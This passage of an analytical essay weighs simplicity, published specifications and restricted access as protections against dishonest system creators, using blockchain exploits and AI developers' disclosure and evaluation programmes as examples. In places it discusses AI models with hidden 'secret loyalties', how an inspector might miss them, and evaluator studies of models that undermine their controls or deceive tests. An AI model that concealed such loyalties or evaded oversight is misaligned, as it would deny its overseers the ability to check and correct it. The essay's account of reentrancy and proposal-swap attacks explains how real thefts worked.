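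Netflix had a similar experience with its prize contest, which produced the program of more than 800 models. The company never used the final winning program because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. It did adopt two of the 107 algorithms that the leading team had combined in 2007.

Rudin's argument is most convincing for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns. A list of three rules can't translate a novel or find a flaw in a program, and a system that can do those things has to be complex somewhere. Simplicity is therefore a realistic requirement for the software that limits an AI model, but rarely for the model itself.

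### Complexity that moves elsewhere

Simplifying one part of a system can make another part more complicated. In *Ethereum simplifying Layer 1*, a commenter on the forum of Grin, a rival blockchain, objects to Buterin's plan because the complexity remains if somebody has to keep all the old rules so that people can check every transaction since the network began. The commenter also notes that Buterin does not count the old rules as part of the protocol's core.

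Buterin accepts that the old code will survive, so *Simplifying the L1* aims to shrink only the code that a computer needs to take part in the network today. Software that interprets old transactions would be kept outside that code, where newcomers could ignore it and a bug in it could not cause disagreement across the network about which transactions are valid. He compares this to Rosetta, Apple's software for running old programs on its new computers.

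This is a good answer for people who join the network later, but a weaker one for those with money in old contracts. Under the plan, those contracts would eventually run through an interpreter, a program that translates their instructions for the new system. A flaw in the interpreter could cost depositors money even if the core worked perfectly. As fewer people remembered the old rules, the remaining experts would become more like the high priests Buterin warns about.

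Complexity can also move to companies outside the system. Bitcoin's rules are simple enough for a teenager to understand, but many people bought bitcoin through FTX, whose private software and accounts they could not inspect. The simple protocol protected them only if they withdrew their coins and held them themselves, which many found inconvenient.

### Surprising behaviour from simple rules

A person can understand every rule of a system and still not know what it will do. Langton's ant, a mathematical toy from 1986, shows this with two rules. An imaginary ant stands on a grid of white squares. It turns right if its square is white and left if it is black, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one step. Hardly anyone would guess from these rules that the ant wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps, then starts to build a straight diagonal road, repeating the same 104 steps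 forever.

Similar surprises have occurred where money was at stake. Bitcoin rewards computers, known as miners, for adding blocks of transactions to the chain, and each miner should earn roughly in proportion to its computing power. *Encapsulated vs systemic complexity in protocol design* calls this mechanism extremely simple but notes that it allows selfish mining, in which a group of miners keeps new blocks secret for a while so that the others waste effort on blocks the network will discard. In 2013, when Bitcoin had been running for almost five years, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed that a group with more than a third of the computing power could earn more than its share this way, and that a smaller group could do so under favourable conditions.

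Simple rules therefore let anyone discover a system's surprises, even though they don't make it predictable. Eyal and Sirer were university researchers with no inside knowledge of Bitcoin. Anyone can run Langton's ant on a home computer and see the road appear, and its inventor has no private logs that reveal more. Insiders keep an advantage if working out the consequences of the rules takes far more computing power than the public can afford, or if the behaviour depends on data that only they have. A trading program with ten published rules and a private feed of customers' orders would still favour its owner.

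### One flaw in every copy

The more systems share a pattern, the more damage a flaw in it can do. Suppose 100 systems each have a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one system is flawed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and almost no chance that all of them are. If all 100 are copies of the same template, there is a 99 percent chance that none is flawed and a 1 percent chance that all of them are. The expected number of flawed systems is one in both cases, but an attacker who finds the shared flaw can use it against all 100 systems. This gives attackers, including insiders on the team that maintains the template, a much stronger reason to look for it.

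Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism" addresses part of this danger. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, explains it as minimising the subsystems that are shared or relied on by others. When many systems share a subsystem, one fault can disable them all, as happened in November 2017 to digital wallets made by the company Parity. Hundreds of wallets depended on a single library contract on the Ethereum blockchain. A user found that nobody had claimed ownership of the library, took ownership and triggered its self-destruct function. This froze 587 wallets containing about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Separate copies of the library would have had the same flaw, but the user could not have disabled them all at once.

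When projects copy code, nobody may be responsible for repairing the copies. Many lending projects copied the code of Compound, a well-known lending service. In a newly opened market with almost no deposits, an attacker could inflate the apparent value of a tiny deposit, borrow other customers' money against it and use a rounding error to take the deposit back. Hundred Finance lost about $7 million this way in April 2023. Analysts published explanations, and projects could prevent the attack inexpensively by putting some money into each new market before opening it. Yet attackers used the same weakness to take about $2 million from Onyx Protocol in November 2023 and $20 million from Sonne Finance in May 2024. The common pattern had made these systems easier for outsiders to understand, including the attackers.

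Systems can share a design pattern without sharing code. Several independent teams write the software that runs Ethereum from one common specification, so a bug in one team's program need not affect the others. A simpler specification makes it easier to write another version, which is one of the benefits Buterin lists. The teams can also check one another, and if an insider planted something in one program, the others would usually reject its results. However, an error in the specification itself would appear in every program that follows it correctly.

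### More readable neural networks

Neural networks are the hardest case for simplicity, since their rules come from training. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others, so its effects spread across the whole system in much the way Buterin warns about. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks simpler inside by training small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each unit could affect only a few others. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

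The researchers then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task did not need. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in a few sentences. Early in the network, one unit detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later part copies the type from the opening mark to the end. When the researchers removed this circuit, the model could no longer do the task, which is better evidence for their explanation than a plausible interpretation of the units alone.

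Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Making the weights sparser made a model easier to understand but less capable. However, a larger sparse model could be both more capable and easier to understand than a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while commercial models have billions. They tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one, but their results were preliminary.

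The readable circuits also covered only tasks that the researchers had picked in advance, such as closing quotation marks. Someone who hid a secret loyalty in such a model would put it elsewhere, and an inspector would have to think of the right situation before she could isolate the circuit responsible. This would be easier than in an ordinary network of the same ability, because she would have fewer connections to trace. But the model would have to be sparse, and a developer with something to hide has no reason to pay for that.

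## The case for publishing full specifications

Creators who cannot make a system simple can still publish how it works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that an army should expect the enemy to get hold of its cipher system and should choose one that stays secure anyway. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, users only have to protect the key, a short secret that they can change. If the enemy captures one of an army's 2,000 identical cipher machines, the army can send out a new key, whereas it would have to replace every machine if its messages were safe only because nobody else knew how the machines worked.

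The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "The enemy knows the system being used". Kerckhoffs and Shannon were thinking of foreign armies and spies, who may not know the system, but a dishonest creator always knows it. A design that is secure only while it stays secret therefore cannot protect users from the people who designed it.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. They accept that hiding a well-built system's design makes an attacker's work harder, because she first has to find out how the system works, but they object to relying on this. Hiding a design doesn't remove its flaws, and it prevents people who would have reported them from finding them.

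Security engineers took decades to reach this view, and companies often threatened researchers who found flaws. Many companies now pay researchers to report them. Researchers usually tell the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through competitions that require every entrant to publish a full description. SIKE, the isogeny-based scheme that two outsiders broke in 2022, was a candidate in one of these competitions, so it failed before it could become a standard.

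Hall and colleagues also want specifications to include a threat model, a statement of the dangers a system does and does not protect against. They think AI developers have paid more attention to what their systems can guarantee than to what they can't. For a purchasing agent, a useful entry might be that nobody has tested whether it favours particular suppliers, so customers would know to test for that.

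### A duty to explain

The argument from Kerckhoffs's principle rests on creators' own interest in security. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that some creators also have a moral duty to explain their systems. His argument concerns people who use computers to govern, meaning to settle and enforce an institution's rules. A welfare agency does this when its software decides who receives benefits, and so does a social media company when its software removes posts.

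Lazar thinks that even people who use such power for good ends must follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge, and that the public must be able to find out whether they meet these conditions. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to appoint 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of who was chosen. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and says he is a constable. Even if the system did choose him, he cannot prove it, and Lazar doubts that he has any authority over you.

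Lazar thinks reasonably competent citizens should be able to learn which rules a system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a decision. They should also be able to trace each important choice to a person with the authority to make it. Lazar does not think the public needs a technical account of how an AI model works.

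Even one of these items can reveal a lot. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent debt notices to thousands of people who, by its calculations, had received too much in benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from January to June, then lost her job and lived on benefits. The system would assume she earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing, and demand some of her benefits back. The government had no legal right to calculate debts this way. A welfare lawyer could have spotted the error from a one-sentence description of the rule.

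Lazar's argument supports something less than full publication. It applies to systems that govern people, which probably excludes a private trading program. It also calls for explanations, but a dishonest creator can give a clear explanation that leaves out a backdoor. Outsiders need something to check the explanation against to detect the omission.

### What "full" would mean

A full specification has to include both a description of how the system should behave and the parts that make it behave as it does. It also has to name the people who can change each part.

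| Part | Smart contract | AI model | Who may change it | Published for leading commercial AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | What each function should do and must never do | What the model should do, refuse and disclose | The creators, or a DAO's members by vote | By some developers |
| Code and settings | Source code that matches the program on the blockchain, with its fees, limits and owners | Training code and the software around the model | For a contract, nobody or whoever controls the proxy; for a model, the developer | Mostly not |
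| Weights | None | The exact numbers in use | The developer | Only for open-weight models |
| Training data | None | The data, or at least its sources and how the developer chose them | The developer | Usually only a summary |
| Prompts | None | Every standing instruction, with the date of each change | The developer and companies that build products on the model | By a few developers |
| Versions used only inside the company | Rarely important | Which versions exist, what they can do and who uses them | The developer | Very little |

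A smart contract's creators can publish everything listed in its column with almost no downside. Publishing is riskier for an AI developer because releasing the weights, for example, would let anyone misuse the model.

The older security debate did not have to deal with training data. A company can publish the software that checks passwords and keep the passwords private, because the two are separate. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data, which Hall and colleagues point out may include private records or other people's property. Removing names may not protect those people, since researchers identified customers in data that AOL and Netflix had released without names. Releasing only the weights can still expose some training data, because models memorise parts of it.

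### What developers now publish

Leading developers are most willing to publish the intended behaviour of their systems. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document exists partly because the company does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". The current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the most basic, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

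The Model Spec also covers who may direct the models. OpenAI writes the document and sets the outer boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers who build on a model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. Readers can learn that OpenAI has final authority, but not which people at OpenAI exercise it.

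Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Much of it explains the company's reasons, because Anthropic wants Claude to apply them in situations that no rule covers. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A Claude model with a secret loyalty to an Anthropic executive would break that instruction, but the published text would be unchanged. The constitution applies to the models Anthropic offers the general public, and the company has said some specialised models do not fully fit it.

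These documents are hard to use as specifications because so much depends on judgement. An inspector can check whether a program stays under a spending limit, but two reasonable inspectors may disagree about whether an answer showed enough care. Examples could narrow the disagreement, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An earlier version was more ambitious in that OpenAI intended it to cover every reason its models should refuse a request, according to the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

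Developers publish much less about the other parts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score was about 40 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some of the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and how people used their models.

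The law requires some disclosure, but mostly in summary form. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare detailed technical documentation, which they give to EU officials on request, and share some information with companies that build on their models.

Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training data. The other, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model with revenue above $500 million has to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model it releases, but it may remove trade secrets from both. It also has to send the state confidential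 summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

Neither the EU nor California requires companies to publish their weights, prompts or model specs. If the most detailed information leaves the company at all, it goes to officials. Companies say this secrecy is necessary to protect costly research. Hall and colleagues reply that software companies once made the same argument about security, and that greater openness does not seem to have crippled their industry.

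### The DAO

Smart contracts come much closer to full publication, and The DAO was an early test of how well that protects investors. Slock.it, a German software company, launched this investment fund on Ethereum in April 2016. Investors sent ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that gave them votes and a share of any profits. Any token holder could propose a project, and the contract would pay for it automatically if enough holders approved. *Towards Enhanced Oversight of "Self-Governing" Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Minn, 2019) explains that the designers wanted to do without a fund manager, who would know more than the investors and might put his own interests first. The DAO raised about $150 million in four weeks.

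Anyone could read The DAO's code. Its published terms gave the code precedence over any description in ordinary language, so whatever the code did was officially what it was supposed to do. Readers therefore had no specification to check the code against.

The contract performed two steps in the wrong order. When an investor withdrew money, it sent the ether before reducing her recorded balance. An attacker with 100 ether in the fund could have a small program receive the payment and immediately request another withdrawal. The recorded balance would still be 100, so the contract would pay again, and twenty such payments would total 2,000 ether.

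On June 17, 2016, an attacker, apparently an outsider, used the mistake to take about $50 million. Security researchers had been publishing warnings about The DAO's code since late May, and one group had called for a moratorium on the fund. Because the code was public, honest readers had a chance to find the mistake, but Slock.it did not fix it in time.

A delay built into the contract kept the attacker from cashing in the ether immediately. Slock.it's founders, The DAO's biggest investors and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, proposed changing the blockchain's records so that investors would get their money back. Opponents replied that "code is law" and that nobody should rescue investors from a contract they had agreed to. Most of the network adopted the change on July 20. Investors could not have learned from reading the code that the records could be changed,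 because the power to change them lay outside the contract.

Publication had not taken power away from the creators either. Slock.it chose a group of curators, many with ties to the Ethereum Foundation, without consulting the investors. The curators were supposed to screen out fraudulent proposals, but Minn, drawing on a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows that they also decided which proposals came to a vote, in what order and for how long. They could halve the required turnout every other week, which would have cut it to an eighth within six weeks. Investors could propose to replace a curator, but the curators decided whether to put that proposal to a vote.

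The voting rules gave investors a good reason not to vote against proposals they disliked. Investors who voted could not sell or withdraw their tokens until the vote was over, while those who abstained could leave at any time.

Minn describes how Slock.it could have abused this arrangement by submitting a sham project, which the friendly curators would approve for a vote and a few large investors would pass. The company did have its own project for The DAO to fund, a lock that would let property owners give approved renters access to their homes. There is no evidence that the project was a sham or that the curators favoured it, and the fund collapsed before anyone could find out. Investors could have discovered most of the curators' powers before investing, but this would not have helped them limit those powers afterwards.

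### Descriptions that do not match the code

In most DAOs, members vote on proposals that have two parts, a description in ordinary language and the code that will run if the proposal passes. In principle, the description is a small specification of the code. In *Understanding Security Issues in the DAO Governance Process*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues tested how well the two match. They collected data on 3,348 active DAOs on nine blockchains and wrote software to compare the descriptions of 35,518 proposals with their code.

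Only 3,018 proposals had descriptions that mentioned everything their code would do. The other 32,500, about 91 percent, had some kind of mismatch, usually an omission. Roughly 22,000 had no usable description of their code, and about 8,000 described it incompletely, for instance by leaving out who would receive a payment. Another 2,400 or so described an action but contained no code. The researchers found no "incorrect" descriptions, meaning ones that denied something the code did.

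When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that about one in five of the omissions the software had reported were not real, sometimes because the details were behind a link. Even so, the true share of incomplete descriptions is probably very high.

Some attackers have relied on members not reading the code. In July 2022 someone copied the description of an earlier proposal at YAM, a DAO, and claimed that the new one would return rewards to the organisation, but its code would have given the attacker control of the governing contract. Ma and colleagues list 13 attacks, of which ten succeeded and three, including this one, were blocked.

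The software flagged all 13 malicious proposals, 12 of them because of their descriptions, but a program that flagged 91.5 percent of proposals at random would catch all 12 about a third of the time (0.915¹² ≈ 0.34). A poor description is hardly a warning sign as long as nearly every honest proposal has one too. If DAOs refused to vote on incomplete proposals, attackers would have to lie outright, and a reader who compared the description with the code could catch them.

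Ma and colleagues also looked for powers that creators had kept, and found that in 176 DAOs, about 5 percent, someone outside the voting system controlled functions that should have belonged to the members. In one, an account the developer chose could change how long votes lasted and how many tokens a member needed to make a proposal. Some of these powers may belong to guardians, whom DAOs appoint to cancel malicious proposals, but most DAOs do not disclose whether they have one. At VPANDA DAO, a developer used a hidden function of this kind to take more than a million locked tokens, worth over $265,000.

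### Whether anyone reads what creators publish

Publishing a specification protects people only if somebody reads it. In October 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal to take the assets of Synthetify, another DAO. The proposal stayed open for seven days, no member voted against it, and the DAO lost $230,000. Ma and colleagues blame the lack of any guide to the DAO's voting process. Of the 3,348 DAOs they studied, only 144 had documentation online and only 71 explained how to take part in governance.

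DAOs with documentation averaged 3,342 voters, compared with 33 for those without. The researchers conclude that documentation encourages participation. It may well do so, but the difference could also be due to size, since large DAOs can afford to maintain a website and would have more voters anyway.

Publishing a system's full specification can protect users who never read it, because one careful reader can warn the rest. Suppose each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of studying the specification closely. With 10,000 users, someone almost certainly will. With 1,000 users the chance is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and with 80 it is 8 percent. Publication is therefore most useful for widely used systems and may do almost nothing for a contract with few users.

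Someone who finds a flaw in published code may exploit it instead of reporting it, as happened with The DAO. Companies can encourage people to report flaws by paying them, but few could match the $50 million that The DAO's attacker took. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix mistakes promptly.

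### Documents that drift away from the system

A reader may also study a specification that no longer describes the system, as happened with Grok's published prompts. In May 2023 the members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, approved a proposal whose code they could inspect. The attacker had set up the code so that he could destroy it and put a different program at the same address, which he did after the vote but before the proposal took effect. The attack cost about $2 million. Ma and colleagues found one DAO whose developer could replace its entire governing contract in the same way, though they think this may have been an accident.

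Careful readers can detect this trick because the blockchain records how each contract was deployed. A program can also confirm that the published source code matches the code in use. There is no equivalent way to check an AI model against a model spec. A user of a commercial model cannot confirm which version she is talking to, and even if she had the weights, she could not tell from them whether the model followed the spec.

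OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods to bring them closer, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. This candour is useful, but it gives a dishonest insider an excuse. If a model breaks the Model Spec in a way that benefits someone at the company, the company can describe the behaviour as one of the gaps it has already admitted.

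California's law deals with a small part of this problem. It forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about whether they follow their own risk plans. The fines, of up to $1 million, are modest for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The state would also need evidence that a statement was false, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

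### The people who explain

Most people will never read a contract's code or a long model spec, so they will rely on somebody who has. Those auditors and consultants could become the new version of Buterin's high priests. Hall and colleagues reply that people already depend on experts. Hardly anyone understands the encryption that protects a credit card payment, yet everyone who pays online benefits because cryptographers have tried to break it. Hall and colleagues think this kind of expert scrutiny matters most when people cannot opt out, for example because their employer chose the payroll system.

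Anyone with the skill can become an expert on a published system, so a customer who distrusts one auditor can hire another. If the creators withhold the specification, she can only ask them. Competition among auditors is weaker when the creators pay them, since an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract.

AI models could give everyone cheap expert help. Ma and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to check whether DAOs' documentation covered six topics. It did well on voting power in a sample they had read themselves, but found none of the passages about how members could leave. Current models are far more capable. But a depositor who asks a model to read a contract for her has to trust the model's developer, and she knows much less about the model than she could learn about the contract.

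### Rules that people can game

Some systems work worse when everyone knows the rules. If website owners knew exactly how a search engine ranked pages, for example, they would design pages to rank highly instead of to be useful. Hall and colleagues consider this a real difference between AI and ordinary security, where a well-designed lock still works after its maker publishes the design. Developers train AI models to score well on particular measures, and publishing a measure makes it easier to game. But leaving the measure out of the specification would hide an essential part of how the model works.

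Lazar answers that the people in charge owe explanations to the political community as a whole, but can give them to its elected representatives. An army should not tell its enemies how it uses AI to choose targets, but it can tell members of parliament in private. Informing representatives instead of publishing to everyone reduces the risk that people will game the system, but the public then has to trust its representatives to understand what they hear.

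Secrecy does not stop insiders from gaming a system, because they already know its rules. Creators who know the price at which a fund's trading program sells can trade ahead of it. If the fund publishes the rule, many traders will try the same thing. The creators will lose their advantage, but the fund's investors may lose more money than before, because the price will fall further before the program sells.

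The fund could publish only the rule's hash, or fingerprint, on the day it adopts the rule, and release the rule itself a year later. Anyone could then use the hash to confirm that the rule is the original one, and compare the rule with the year's trades. Creators who wanted to trade ahead of the program would know that investigators could later look for sales just before the program's own, but for that year nobody else would know which trades to check.

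## The case for restricting understanding to a trusted few or to inspectors

A fund can safely publish a trading rule a year late, because the rule does little harm once the fund has stopped using it. Other knowledge stays dangerous, such as the weights of a model that can find and exploit security flaws. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot get the copies back, add a safeguard to them, or cut off a user who attacks a hospital.

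Publishing the weights would also help honest people, who could test the model for a secret loyalty. The case for restriction is that a few dishonest people can do more harm with some kinds of knowledge than many honest people can prevent. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use such a model for a serious attack. If a million people had it, about ten of them would do so. If only 200 people had it, and they were no worse than average, the chance that any of them would is about 0.2 percent (1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰).

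One careful reader who finds a flaw in a published design can warn everyone else, but the warning only helps people who can act on it in time. Depositors can often withdraw their money from a faulty smart contract within minutes, but a hospital may need months to replace vulnerable equipment, and nobody can quickly make a population immune to a new virus.

### Openness and the race between developers

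In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. The long-term effects are harder to judge and may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive today or to give future generations equal weight.

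Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or future generations. But openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. Suppose one developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs 6 months to test its model properly. It can run the tests and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to 2 months, it would lose the race by running the same tests, so it may skip them.

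Bostrom calls this analysis preliminary. It gives developers a reason to keep secret how to build powerful AI, but no reason to hide who can change a model's system prompt.

Some people who worry about AI want much more secrecy than this. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes what a project would need before it could safely build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work. One requirement is closure, meaning the project keeps its research findings to itself. In the comments, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the institute's 2017 summary, which lists "research closure" alongside strong security, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. The project also needs a large enough lead to spend a long time on safety.

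Besides closure, MIRI wanted developers to understand how their system divided up and solved problems, and to be able to state and check every assumption behind their claim that it was safe. In 2017 it believed that no project met all its conditions. Leading developers still cannot explain their models in nearly this much detail, so a developer that adopted closure now would have secrecy without the understanding MIRI wanted.

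MIRI left the essay unpublished for five years, then released it partly because its staff had come to think that more candid conversations would improve humanity's chances. The essay is about how to run a project, not how to build an AI, so publishing it is compatible with restricting technical understanding to a trusted few.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic adopted a limited form of restriction in April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that other developers would soon have similar abilities and that some of those developers might not be committed to using them safely. Anthropic wanted to give software companies time to prepare.

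It therefore gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

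By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

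Finding flaws had become easier than repairing them. If the partners found 2,000 flaws a month and repaired 1,500, they would know of 5,000 unrepaired flaws after ten months. Publishing that list would be reckless. Restricting access to it protects the public from outside attackers, but also creates a new group of insiders who know how to attack other people's software.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Restriction could therefore give defenders some time, but this would help only if they used it to make repairs. The company also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, far more than it could vet one at a time.

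Anthropic later restricted the dangerous abilities instead of the whole model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to look for misuse.

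None of these users can inspect the model. Glasswing gave its members black-box access to Mythos, so they could use it to search their own software for flaws but could not examine its weights for a backdoor. The programme let a trusted few use the model but left understanding of it almost entirely with Anthropic.

### Whether the few stay trustworthy

Critics of Glasswing mostly accept that Anthropic behaved responsibly. They object that a private company decided whose software was important enough to protect and who could have a tool capable of serious attacks, without any public rules for making such choices. A foreign government that needs an American company's permission to defend its own networks might reasonably feel that it has lost some of its sovereignty. Anyone planning to take power would also have a strong reason to pressure or infiltrate the company that controls access.

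The US government soon showed that it could overrule Anthropic by issuing an export control directive that suspended all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. This may reassure people who fear a company's unchecked power, but it also means that one government can decide at short notice which defenders have the best tools.

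This fear predates Mythos. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open, and wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create general AI and determine its values. Restricting dangerous knowledge reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it also makes misuse more rewarding for those who still have it, because fewer outsiders can detect the misuse or defend themselves. Exclusive access to the best models could even help an AI company's leaders gain political power.

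A small group is not necessarily safe either. If ten executives each have a 1 percent chance of abusing such power over a decade, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is almost 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Vetting may lower each person's chance, but it has failed before. Eddie Tipton was the lottery association's information security director, so a policy of sharing the most sensitive knowledge only with the most trusted staff would have included him.

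There is therefore a strong case for restricting knowledge that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. That case gives much less reason to trust the people who hold the knowledge, so someone outside the group has to be able to check on them.

### Inspectors inside the companies

A company could let independent inspectors learn what a system's creators know and tell the public their conclusions, instead of publishing everything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September 2026 (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He wanted every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and study how it trained its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

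Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company prefers sharing information with independent evaluators to publishing it in full, because some information about its safety work could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. If it succeeded, the systems' creators would no longer be the only people who understood them.

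On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving this kind of access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised similar access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

OpenAI gave each group a subject. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Goodfire is to study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*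 that this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares three of the agreements, and its terms for Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

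| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff and time** | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| **Access** | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and safety documents |
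| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports, with limits on what Apollo can repeat from conversations with staff | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it within agreed categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

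OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. EconoTimes mentions no such right at Anthropic.

OpenAI's limits on conversations drew particular criticism. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

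Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms. The agreement with Transluce is explicitly a pilot, and the two organisations intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

### What inspectors may tell the public

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a report on how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it for about eleven weeks, starting in August. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice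 as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

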